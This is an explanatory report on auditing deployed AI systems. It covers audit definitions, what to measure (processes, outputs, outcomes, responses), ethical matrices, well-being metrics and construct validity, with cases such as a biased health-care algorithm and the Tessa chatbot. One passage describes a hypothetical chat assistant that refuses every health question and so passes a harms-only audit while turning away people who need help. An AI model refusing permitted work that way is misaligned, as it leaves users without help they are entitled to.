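# Auditing AI systems: what a disclosure and audit regime would need to measure

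## What an AI audit is and what it can measure

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, in which an auditor gathers evidence and judges it against stated criteria. The system might be a feed that ranks posts, a chatbot, a driverless car or a tool that sorts job applicants. The auditor might be one of the company's own staff, a customer, a specialist firm, a university team or a public body. Auditing is long established in finance and familiar in health care and education, but auditing AI is recent and people use the word "audit" loosely. Bogen writes in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that one of the first questions facing the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, was what an audit is.

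Even a wholly independent auditor finds only what the audit measures. An auditor asked to check a company's paperwork will report on the paperwork, not on how the product affects its users. Much of the public argument over AI audits is about who should do them, which matters but doesn't settle what they should measure.

### Audits and their neighbours

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, are stricter about the standards. They require each criterion to be a condition that an auditor can verify or observe, precise enough to support an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can get. "The vendor has compared selection rates for men and women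 on the past year's applications" meets this requirement, but the much broader claim "The hiring tool is fair" does not.

An evaluation, in the narrow sense, measures what a system does, for example as an error rate or a score on a standard set of questions. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a criterion. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, recommends that evaluators set the range of acceptable results before they run the test, so that no one can choose a threshold the system is already known to meet. In practice the terms overlap considerably, and one organisation's evaluation may use nearly the same techniques as another's audit.

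An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit and usually produces a prioritized list of risks. Lam and colleagues distinguish the two on this basis, since an audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

Disclosure is the release of information, and it doesn't require anyone to judge the system. A company can publish a long description of its system without having kept any logs that would let an outsider check it. Auditors with confidential access also reach verdicts on systems the public knows little about. Certification is a formal status that follows a favourable verdict. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for high-risk systems to carry a CE label, with a signed declaration of conformity, before they go on the market. The label indicates that the system met the criteria, but buyers have to look elsewhere to learn what the criteria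 were.

Researchers disagree about whether an audit requires formal access to the system. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias in its predictions. Verma and colleagues call this an audit. Lam and colleagues would use the word only when the auditor has formal access, and they regard outside investigations as a separate activity that creates useful public pressure. A definition based on evidence and criteria can cover both kinds of examination, provided the investigators state the criteria they used. Their level of access then affects how much to trust their findings.

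### Why a deployment needs its own audit

A model is a trained component that turns an input, such as a job application, into an output, such as a score. A deployment is an AI system in use by particular people for a particular purpose, and it includes the interface, the staff who read the output and the rules for how they use it. The developer builds the model and the deployer puts it to use, though sometimes one company does both.

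Suppose a model tends to underrate applicants with a gap in their work history. A small charity uses it to summarise forty applications, all of which the manager also reads. The summaries save an afternoon, and the manager can correct any unfair ones. A large retailer uses the same model to score forty thousand applications and automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off. There, the flaw shuts out applicants with gaps, many of them parents or people who have been ill, without anyone at the retailer seeing their names. A test of the model alone would return the same error rate in both cases.

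According to Bogen's survey of assessment practice, model-level measurements often have only a tenuous relationship with downstream effects. In one of its examples, social scientists worked alongside the developers of an AI system to study its introduction in a hospital. They found that much depended on the nurses who interpreted the system's recommendations and communicated them to others, which examining the software alone would not have shown.

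Tests before release are still useful because they can lead to design changes while those are easy to make, whereas an audit that begins after launch may find harm that has already spread. But these tests are predictions about a deployment, and someone has to check them against what happens after release.

### Four things an audit can measure

Health care faced a similar problem. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed judging the quality of medical care by its structure (a hospital's staff, equipment and organisation), its process (what clinicians did for the patient) or its outcome (what happened to the patient's health). He later added that good structure and process count as evidence of quality only where someone has already established that they make good outcomes more likely, a condition that people who borrow the scheme tend to forget.

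Donabedian's scheme, adapted to AI, gives an auditor four things to measure: the organisation's processes, the system's outputs, the outcomes for people, and the organisation's response to earlier findings. The organisation's processes cover Donabedian's category of structure and part of his category of process. The system's outputs correspond roughly to the treatment a patient receives. Donabedian's three categories don't include the response to earlier findings, but an audit regime needs to measure it because audits recur. The four can differ widely, as they can for a tool that sorts job applicants for an employer.

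An audit can examine **the organisation's processes**. The auditor asks the vendor for its test reports and the employer for its policy on human review, and interviews the people responsible. The auditor checks whether anyone tested the tool on applicants like this employer's before switching it on, and whether a named person can overrule it. These process measures are comparatively easy to check. Some of the requirements in the EU's conformity assessments are of this type, such as keeping sufficient technical records. A vendor can meet every process requirement with a tool that sorts applicants badly, because a test record shows little beyond the fact that the test took place.

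**The system's outputs.** The auditor examines what the tool does with applications. One method is to submit pairs of applications that differ in a single respect, such as the applicant's name, much as investigators of housing discrimination have long sent matched testers to landlords. Another is to compare selection rates between groups. If 400 women and 600 men apply, and the tool puts forward 84 of the women and 180 of the men, the selection rates are 21% and 30%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70. New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to obtain this ratio.

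**Outcome metrics** track what happens to the applicants after the tool has produced its list. Suppose the employer interviews everyone on the list and hires 20 women and 30 men. That is 5% of the women who applied and 5% of the men, so the hiring rates don't show the disparity in the tool's outputs. But 24% of the women interviewed were hired, compared with 17% of the men, which hints that women had to meet a higher standard to get on the list and that some who were rejected would have got the job. This is only a hint, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. The best evidence would be how the rejected applicants would have done, but the employer has no record of that. Outcomes are what people ultimately care about, but they are the hardest of the four to measure and to trace back to the tool.

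An audit can measure how a company responded to earlier findings. If last year's audit found that a tool marked down applicants over fifty, this year's auditor can ask what the company changed and then measure the gap again. The new measurement matters more, because a company can log a finding as resolved even if the gap hasn't changed. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own internal evaluations. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines, any audit report that is not wholly positive must suggest improvements and a timetable, which gives the next auditor a list to work from. Repeat measurement can also detect improvement. After the Gender Shades study compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis systems across gender and skin tone, three major providers substantially reduced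 the disparities.

Donabedian's condition is important for AI audits because an auditor who checks only processes or outputs relies on a link between those and people's lives. Trials have established such a link for a few medical procedures, but nobody has established one for most uses of AI. That is a reason to measure at least some outcomes directly, even when the other three are easier to measure.

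### Who the auditor is, and how wide the question

Audits are classified by the auditor's relationship to the company. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer does the examining, as when an employer checks a vendor's tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is outside both the company and its customers. People disagree about how to classify the most common case, an outside firm paid by the company it audits. Bogen reports that many people class such firms as second parties because of the contract, while Lam and colleagues accept them as independent if rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest exist.

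Audits that share a label can differ widely, as two audits of hiring software in Bogen's survey show. ORCAA audited HireVue's video-interview assessments. HireVue published the report but required readers to accept a legal agreement first, and the report did not disclose how far HireVue had influenced the wording. Academic researchers who audited another vendor, pymetrics, made their contract, protocol and budget public. Their university received the money as a research grant before they delivered any results, and the contract barred pymetrics from editing or suppressing the findings, except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest. Both audits had outside auditors, a paying client and a narrow brief, but readers have better grounds for confidence in the pymetrics audit.

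The Center for Democracy and Technology therefore treats independence as a matter of degree. What counts is how much control the company has over which systems the auditor sees, which questions the auditor may ask and what becomes public, and whether the auditor hopes for repeat business. This is one of two axes in the centre's framework. The other is scope, meaning how specific a question the assessor sets out to answer. Bogen divides it into four bands, which would look something like this for the applicant-sorting tool:

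| Scope | What the assessor does | Applied to the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Looks for harms without a fixed list | Talks to recruiters and rejected applicants about what went wrong |
| Structured | Works through a set list of possible harms | Considers discrimination, privacy and accessibility in turn |
| Focused | Investigates one harm by several methods | Studies the treatment of disabled applicants through tests, records and interviews |
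| Specific | Compares one figure or fact with a standard | Calculates the impact ratio for women and men |

An auditor's independence and an audit's specificity are separate, though people often confuse them. A company's own staff can run a very specific test, and a campaign group with no ties to the company can explore very widely. In practice the two are in some tension, because outsiders with the most freedom to publish tend to have the least access to the system, and some questions can't be answered without access.

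Specific assessments produce results that people can compare across companies and act on, but they miss whatever the metric leaves out. Exploratory assessments can catch harms that nobody had foreseen, but they give a company that assesses itself a lot of room to avoid awkward subjects, and an outsider will struggle to show that it did so. An audit in the strict sense, with criteria and a verdict, belongs towards the specific end of the scope axis, so somebody has to do the broader work first, or the criteria will reflect whatever was easiest to count. Independence does not solve this problem. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

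### The comparison with financial audit

Proposals for AI audits are often modeled on financial audits. Investors and lenders cannot inspect a company's books, so an independent accountant checks the company's statements against accepted standards and gives an opinion they can rely on. Lam and colleagues, who are affiliated with a company that performs AI audits, want a similar system for algorithms, with public criteria, accredited auditors and at least partial publication of the results.

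An auditor can test a system directly or judge the quality of the evidence from the company's own tests, which is closer to what an accountant does with a set of accounts. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on the second approach. It is efficient and spares auditors from judging their own tests, though Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The second approach also limits what an audit can measure about outcomes, because an auditor who reviews only the company's evidence will learn only about the effects that the company chose to study.

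The analogy gives way at the rulebook. Accountants disagree about hard cases, but they have shared rules on what counts as revenue and when to record a loss. Verma and colleagues find that AI auditing lacks the established tools, metrics and expertise of the older fields, and for the effects of AI on people there are few agreed rules of any kind. A dispute at the American lending company Upstart shows what this means in practice. An outside monitor was trying to determine whether Upstart could use a lending model that was just as accurate but produced less disparity between groups. As Bogen recounts, the monitor and the company reached an impasse over the method, and in particular over how the measurements should allow for statistical uncertainty. They had the data and a fairly precise question, and still had no common rule for answering it. Any rulebook would also need frequent revision,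 since AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

A second difference would remain even with better rules. A clean opinion on a company's accounts means that they fairly present its finances, not that the company is a sound investment, and investors know this. A similar AI audit could confirm every claim a vendor makes about its hiring tool without showing whether applicants are better off. It can assess the effect on applicants only if someone has written criteria that cover them.

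The matter is pressing in December 2026 because AI companies are hiring auditors before the audit criteria are set. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six large AI companies have agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to engage an external auditor by 31 December, a month before their deadline for minimum internal standards on safety controls. Even if those standards arrive on time, they will cover technical controls, and nobody has yet settled what an auditor should measure about the people a deployed system affects.

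## Choosing the outcomes a deployment should be judged on

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places in these programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital.

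The tool accurately predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients (about $1,800 a year less in this data), so an accurate forecast of cost underestimates how ill Black patients are.

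An auditor who checked only the tool's accuracy would have passed it. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it defined accuracy as success in predicting cost. Even a test for racial bias would have found little if the auditor had compared the scores with spending, because the disparity appears only when the scores are compared with health.

To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute that rise to a change in what the tool predicts, but Obermeyer's team tested such a change separately and found a smaller effect. The top-scoring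 group was 14.1% Black when they trained a new model to predict total cost, and 26.7% Black when they trained the same kind of model to predict chronic conditions. The simulation produced a larger effect partly because it used patients' actual illnesses, which aren't available to a model in advance. The tool's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. A version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

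Cost had some merit as a target, since the programmes exist partly to save money. Illness is also an imperfect target, because the places would ideally go to the patients who would gain most from them, and health systems only assume that these are the sickest. Choosing between these targets means deciding what the programme is for, so an auditor who accepts the developer's target also accepts the developer's view of the programme's purpose.

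### Where outcome metrics come from

Auditors rarely have to invent outcome metrics, because social scientists have spent decades developing measures of well-being. The simplest is a single survey question that asks people to rate their current satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reports that the answers correlate with how people make major life decisions, are similarly reliable across cultures and are informative enough for governments to use in evaluating policies. The question is broad for an audit, though. Someone's answer depends far more on their health, work and family than on which chatbot they use, so the effect of a single product will usually be small and hard to detect.

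The OECD's Better Life Index divides well-being into eleven areas, including housing, jobs, health, safety and civic engagement. Its indicators include official statistics and self-reports. For safety, it uses the homicide rate and the share of people who say they feel safe walking alone at night, which can move in different directions. An auditor of a delivery app might use the index's measure of the share of people working very long hours, which the app's own dashboard may well omit.

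IEEE 7010 applies this approach to AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards, published it in 2020 as a recommended practice, which companies are free to ignore. Schiff and Ayesh (2020) call it one of the first international standards to focus on the social and ethical implications of AI, and say it offers guidance to people who design, deploy and buy these systems. It collects hundreds of existing indicators from sources such as the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Values Survey. It also proposes comparing users with non-users before and after a change to a system, but when Stray looked in 2020, there seemed to be no published examples of this.

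These lists have the advantage that experts argued over them at length and the audited company didn't write them. But most were designed for countries and cities. The OECD's index, for example, includes voter turnout but not political hostility, which a news feed seems more likely to affect. Some newer standards are closer to particular products. IEEE's *PARs Under Development* lists a 2026 recommended practice on "emulated empathy" in general-purpose AI systems, which is directly relevant to chatbots that people confide in. Often the best source is the field in which the system operates. The problem in the health-care study showed up in counts of chronic conditions from hospital records, and it probably wouldn't have shown up in a life-satisfaction survey.

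### Stray's five steps

A company with a list of indicators must still decide which ones to use and how. Jonathan Stray proposed a five-step process for this in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, published by the Partnership on AI in April 2020. The Partnership is a non-profit whose funding members then included Facebook and Google. One of Stray's examples is the unstable income of gig workers. For an app that assigns deliveries to couriers, the five steps might go as follows.

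1. The company selects a well-being metric, perhaps from an existing framework. Stray thinks the involvement of affected people matters most here. The couriers might choose security of income.
2. It defines a proxy that it can collect data on, that covers only the people the system affects and that it can estimate for decisions the system hasn't yet made. The week-to-week variation in each courier's earnings from the app would qualify.
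3. It judges the team that runs the system on this proxy.
4. The team may write the proxy into the software, so that the app spreads quiet periods more evenly among couriers. It may also find a remedy outside the software, such as guaranteed minimum pay for a shift.
5. The company keeps re-examining the metric. Earnings might have become steadier only because everyone earns less, or couriers might now worry more about accidents.

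Stray says metrics need continual revision because people learn to game any measure that becomes a target, and because the world changes, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic broke many machine-learning models. Revision makes an auditor's job harder, because a company that can change its metric every year can drop one that has begun to show poor results. Reporting the old and new metrics side by side for a year or two would reduce this problem.

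Writing the metric into the software is the riskiest step, because an optimising system tends to sacrifice whatever the metric omits. If a chatbot's developer optimises for satisfaction but doesn't measure sleep, changes that keep people up late can look like improvements. An auditor should therefore measure some outcomes that the company doesn't optimise for. In Stray's main case study, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric, the company omitted a more basic step, publishing no evaluation of whether the change improved anyone's well-being.

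### Starting from the people affected

Stray's process begins with a metric, and it is easy to pick a metric that suits the typical user and forget everyone else. Auditors can instead begin with a list of people, a method that Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, has promoted to several governments. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the agenda for a hearing of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on 27 May 2025, lists O'Neil as a speaker. The slides for the hearing, *Algorithm Audits* (2025), divide the work into three stages: identify harms, define metrics and set targets.

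For the first stage, the slides recommend an "ethical matrix". The auditor lists the groups with a stake in the system, inside and outside the company, and asks each for its concrete legal or ethical concerns. The groups form the rows of a grid, the concerns form the columns, and the auditor colours each cell. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, by O'Neil's firm in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, uses red for a grave harm or the breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow for a lesser worry, and green where the system serves that group well. The colour depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. For instance, a bank's fraud filter can freeze an honest customer's account, which is a major problem for the customer and a moderate one for the bank. If the filter misses a fraud, the bank loses money and other customers hardly care.

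Each serious concern then needs at least one metric, and often several. In *Auditing as policy*, a 2023 note for the OECD, O'Neil suggests that an audit of gender bias in hiring might track candidates' scores, tiers and interview rates. O'Neil compares these metrics to dials in a cockpit, each of which shows some things and misses others. The target for each metric is the limit beyond which its value is unacceptable.

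The California slides apply all three stages to housing advertisements on Facebook, the subject of a settlement between its owner, Meta, and the US Department of Justice. The harm was that the system showed the ads unequally by race and gender. The metric compares the people eligible to see an ad with the people who saw it, and measures how much of the audience would have to shift for the two to match. The targets tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks them.

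A gap between groups may have a legitimate explanation, so the method includes a negotiation over which factors count as one. American mortgage lenders turn down Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and would probably cite differences in credit scores. But credit scores have long counted mortgage payments, while only some versions count rent payments, and only since 2014. This favours homeowners, and decades of racist lending affected who owns a home. For O'Neil's firm, whether credit scores can excuse the gap is a question of ethics and policy that data scientists shouldn't settle alone.

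### A worked example: a general chat assistant

The method works best for a tool with one purpose. In a note for the OECD, O'Neil acknowledges that ChatGPT and Facebook's news feed are "not auditable, at least not comprehensively", and recommends examining one high-risk combination of group and concern at a time.

The chatbot Tessa shows why it helps to split users into groups. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered Tessa on its website as it closed a helpline. The charity withdrew the chatbot in May 2023 after users posted screenshots of harmful diet advice, including a recommendation to keep to a "safe daily calorie deficit". Many adults could read that advice without harm, but it is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. ORCAA's retrospective matrix has separate rows for visitors with eating disorders and for the psychologists who treat such patients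 and may never use the chatbot.

A matrix for a general assistant used by adults and teenagers might start like this. An auditor would show the matrix to each group to find out what is wrong with it.

| Affected group | Outcomes that matter to them | Candidate metrics | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults using it for work and information | Sound decisions; skills they can still use without it | Errors in advice that people acted on; performance on similar tasks without the assistant | Finished answers save time now but may weaken skills |
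| Adults confiding in it | Less loneliness; help in a crisis | Loneliness questionnaires, repeated over months; share of people in crisis who reached human help | Warm replies please users but may displace friends |
| Teenagers | Learning; sleep; no encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating | Unaided test results; hours of sleep; screening questionnaires for eating disorders | Age checks and monitoring protect teenagers but reduce everyone's privacy |
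| Users' families (often non-users) | Time and trust within the household | Surveys of partners, parents and children | Parents may want to see chats that teenagers want to keep private |
| People whom users write about or target (non-users) | Privacy; freedom from fraud and harassment | Confirmed complaints; losses from fraud that involved the assistant | Refusals that stop harassers also stop victims drafting a complaint |
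| The wider public (mostly non-users) | Accurate beliefs about public affairs; a range of views | Knowledge surveys; variety of positions people can describe fairly | Users may prefer answers that agree with them |

Half the rows consist mainly of people who don't use the assistant, so a survey of its customers would miss them. Some of the conflicts are within one person, like the adult who wants a quick answer today and a skill next year. Evidence can help resolve these, because an auditor can measure whether the skill declines. Other conflicts are between people, such as a parent and a teenager who disagree about privacy, and no measurement will resolve them.

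Encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating among teenagers should come first on the method's test of severity. It is less common than wrong answers about tax, but a single case can be fatal.

### Measuring benefits as well as harms

ORCAA says of its own work that an audit "raises alerts only to problems". Limiting audits in this way makes sense because people agree more readily on what counts as harm than on what counts as a good life, and the law mostly prohibits harms. Companies also have a strong incentive to measure and advertise benefits themselves.

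If an audit measures only harms, a system can score well by doing nothing. A chat assistant that refuses every question about health will never give dangerous medical advice, but it will also turn away someone who has misread the dose on a bottle of painkillers, and the audit won't record that person. At the California hearing, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that using an ineffective system to judge people is unfair to them even if it treats every race and gender alike, according to a transcript from the news organisation CalMatters. He described a tool that scored job candidates from video. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background, the scores improved dramatically.

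Whether an outcome counts as a harm or a missed benefit also depends on the baseline. Black patients in the health-care study missed out on extra nursing, which was a harm compared with a fair allocation but only a missed benefit compared with having no programme. The assessment of Tessa likewise depends on whether the alternative was an empty web page or a helpline with human staff. An auditor who records only harms still has to choose a baseline, which raises many of the same questions as measuring benefits.

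In interviews, ORCAA's auditors ask each group how the system could fail them and how it could succeed. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* goes further, arguing that every ethical AI system should have the implicit aim of improving human well-being. That seems a lot to require of a system with a narrow purpose, such as a spam filter. Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school, has proposed a Prosocial AI Index, a grid of sixteen cells that crosses four aspects of how an organisation builds and uses a system (tailored, trained, tested and targeted) with four aims (purpose, people, prosperity and planet). The index is useful because it assesses benefits and environmental harms together. But its questions, such as whether a system advances "a mission that all stakeholders can be proud of", are too vague for an auditor to answer yes or no.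 Walther also suggests that the "tested" and "people" cell would have exposed the bias in the health-care algorithm far earlier, but this would have happened only if the tester had thought to compare scores with illness.

An audit could reasonably measure both the benefit the deployer promises and the harms affected groups fear. The deployer of a homework assistant would have to show that pupils learn, while the deployer of a spam filter would have to show only that it catches spam without losing real messages. The report should present benefits and harms separately, so that a large convenience for many people can't cancel out a serious injury to a few.

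### Whose values count

All of this assumes that someone can legitimately say which outcomes are good, and critics doubt it on several grounds. One is that people disagree about what is prosocial. Many want news feeds to show "diverse" content, for example, but Stray describes liberal, deliberative and radical schools of thought about what diversity is for, each of which calls for a different design. The Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* (2021) describes professional reviewers of local news who found that 85 of 100 top stories in one feed for Des Moines came from four outlets. They called for more variety but didn't specify how many outlets would be enough.

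People disagree less about outcomes when the outcomes are concrete. Even those with very different ideas of a good society can agree that fewer teenagers should relapse into an eating disorder, and an audit can use such points of agreement without ranking everything else. Some disputes are also partly factual. Advocates of diverse feeds often hope to reduce polarization, but Stray cites evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase it. And a company that declines to choose a social goal still has a goal, often clicks or time spent. These arguments for choosing outcomes seem strong for health and safety but much weaker for politics, where an audit might do better to report several measures without giving a verdict.

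A second objection is that well-being targets are paternalistic. If adults want to watch videos until three in the morning, it isn't obvious that an auditor should count this against the platform. Stray acknowledges the danger but replies that large-scale optimisation is already happening, and that ignorance and inaction are unlikely to be better. Platforms could give users more control instead, but people who run recommendation systems told the Partnership that only 1% or 2% of users ever adjust a setting, so someone has to choose the default that most people will get. The Partnership points out that people might use better controls more. Even if a default is needed, it could aim at something other than well-being, such as what users say they want. A more convincing reply to the objection is that measuring an outcome is much less intrusive than steering people towards it. An audit can report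 how many users regret staying up late without stopping them from doing it. The objection is also weaker when the users are thirteen-year-olds.

Thirdly, some rights should not be traded for higher average welfare. Suppose a chat assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for the 95% of its users who are adults and lowers it by 2 points for the 5% who are teenagers. The average still rises by 0.09 points, so an audit of the average alone would report success. Stray warns that totals can hide damage to a subgroup or a single city. Reporting each group separately partly solves this problem, and the red cells of the ethical matrix solve more of it because they mark hard constraints that apply whatever the other cells contain. Some entitlements shouldn't be judged by their effect on welfare at all. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to verify that people can challenge a decision and reach a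 responsible human, and people are owed that even if appeals make nobody measurably happier. Rights can still conflict with one another, as privacy and child protection do in the table, and a red cell doesn't determine which right should take priority.

The free speech objection is the hardest to answer. If a regulator required a feed to reduce political hostility, the easiest way to comply might be to demote heated but lawful argument. Stray notes that a fall in measured polarization may only mean that minority voices have been silenced. Defenders of outcome metrics can reply that ranking by engagement also decides whose speech gets heard. But a company's choice differs from one imposed by the state, and in the United States that difference matters under the Constitution.

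Auditors could favour outcomes that don't depend on anyone's viewpoint, such as sleep or time users regret spending, and could pair any measure of hostility with a measure of how widely minority opinions spread. Governments could require platforms to measure and publish outcomes without setting targets for them, or could follow the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess risks, including risks to free expression. Even publishing a number creates pressure, so these steps would reduce the danger but not remove it.

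### Letting affected people choose

If the choice of outcomes depends on values, the people affected by the results have a claim to take part in it. Stray describes the best-developed example, a system that Lee and colleagues built in 2019 with a non-profit that matches donated food with volunteer drivers and local charities. Each match involves trade-offs. One charity may be ten minutes away, while another is half an hour away in a poorer neighbourhood and hasn't received a donation for weeks.

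The researchers worked with people from each group to build numerical models of how they would weigh factors such as travel time, neighbourhood poverty and the time since the last donation. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a ranked-choice voting rule combines the rankings to pick one. A volunteer who cares mostly about short drives can influence the result but can't decide it alone. The method also leaves a record of whose preferences went into the system, which an auditor could inspect.

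It had conditions that most deployments lack. The groups were identifiable, shared a goal, and were few enough to consult properly. In 2020, Stray left its use on a large commercial platform to future research and admitted that it isn't obvious how to ask a billion users what to optimise for. Stray also draws on research by Robertson and Salehi to point out that inequality can restrict what people are able to choose. For example, someone who would prefer a benefits office not to use an algorithm at all gains little from setting its weights.

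More recent work still consists largely of studies and proposals. *Beyond Bias Detection* examines how people without technical training audit public-sector AI, arguing that they know things about local needs and ideas of fairness that experts may miss. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* describes a way to tune a model for public health using community feedback, but tests it in a simulation. Participation also remains mostly optional in law. The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and identify the groups affected, but Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that it encourages deployers to involve those groups only "where appropriate". They propose making participation mandatory for consequential public uses and letting affected communities influence a system's objectives before deployment.

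They also propose a requirement that doesn't depend on solving the problem of scale. Every audit would record who selected the system's objective, what alternatives they considered, which proxies they used and why those proxies represent the social goal. For the health-care algorithm, someone would have had to write down why the cost of a patient's care was a fair measure of that patient's need.

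## Turning an outcome into a measure

An auditor cannot observe emotional dependence on a chatbot directly, and has to infer it from how long someone spends with the chatbot, what they type and how they answer a questionnaire. Social scientists call such a concept a construct. Most outcomes worth choosing are constructs, including loneliness, political hostility and the need for medical care, so an auditor has to measure them indirectly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. The health-care algorithm had a problem with construct validity because its developers used the cost of care to measure the need for it.

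Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels from an idea to a number, adapting a scheme from political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that lists the observable signs. The instruments are the questionnaires, instructions to raters or software used to detect those signs, and the measurements are the numbers they produce.

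OpenAI's work on ChatGPT illustrates all four. People might take dependence on a chatbot to include consulting it about every decision, losing sleep over it or grieving when the company retires a model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) narrows this to patterns such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company looked for possible signs of these patterns in conversations and estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show them. Someone who has many friends but no longer makes any decision unaided might fall outside that definition. A psychologist or a parent can object to the definition without knowing how the detection software works, which is a large part of why Wallach and colleagues want developers to settle it separately from the instruments.

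Developers often don't define precisely what a test should measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers but gave them only a broad definition of a stereotype. Each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counted as one, and workers may have reached different answers.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results when the thing being measured hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A model that inferred teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the scores must have reflected something else.

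Reliability checks can also catch design errors before they hurt anyone. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a one-month window that opened when the person applied. If someone earning £1,000 a month was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall in one window. The system would then treat the person as earning £2,000 a month and reduce their benefit. If the developers had shifted the window by a few days and repeated the calculation, they would have seen the result change.

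A reliable measure can still be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI models as judges, associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity. Averaging many measurements removes most of the random error but not systematic error, such as the error from using a ruler whose first two centimetres have broken off.

Jacobs and Wallach break construct validity into seven aspects, and an auditor will probably use four of them most. Face validity means that the results look plausible. This is a weak test because it depends on who is looking, but it takes little effort and a failure is informative. Wallach and colleagues work through a measure of text that demeans social groups, which counts patterns such as comparing people to animals or diseases. Someone checking the list of patterns might notice within minutes that it contains no slurs.

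A measure has content validity if it includes everything that belongs to the concept and nothing that doesn't. The courtroom tool COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. People with direct experience are often best at finding such gaps. In the demeaning-text example, disabled people might point out that the list omits the habit of calling them "inspirational".

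Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Measures disagreed about Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who received a low score from a model like the one that rated Clifford but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. Agreement is reassuring only if someone has already validated the other measure. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, because they share the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach quote a warning that a new measure which exactly matches an old one is probably unnecessary, though an auditor might still want the new one if it costs a tenth as much.

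The fourth is discriminant validity, meaning the measure doesn't just track a related concept. If a score for emotional dependence rises and falls with hours of use, it probably measures heavy use, and it will flag programmers who keep a chatbot open all day. One check is whether the score stays low for people who use the product heavily but show no other sign of dependence.

The remaining aspects concern a measure's usefulness and effects. A valid measure should predict related facts that didn't go into it (predictive validity) and support what researchers already know about the concept (hypothesis validity). The health-care algorithm lacked predictive validity because Black and White patients with the same predicted costs differed in health. Consequential validity covers the effects of using the measure. For example, a company that uses its demeaning-text measure as a filter may block members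 of the demeaned groups who ask for help writing about their own lives.

Validity is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it should be stronger where the stakes are higher. A measure that works in one setting may fail in another, so an auditor who gives thirteen-year-olds a loneliness questionnaire designed for adults has to check its validity again.

### What existing measures cover

Auditors can find hundreds of ready-made measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers. Its database search ended in August 2023, so the collection mostly predates research on the current generation of chatbots. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also observes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

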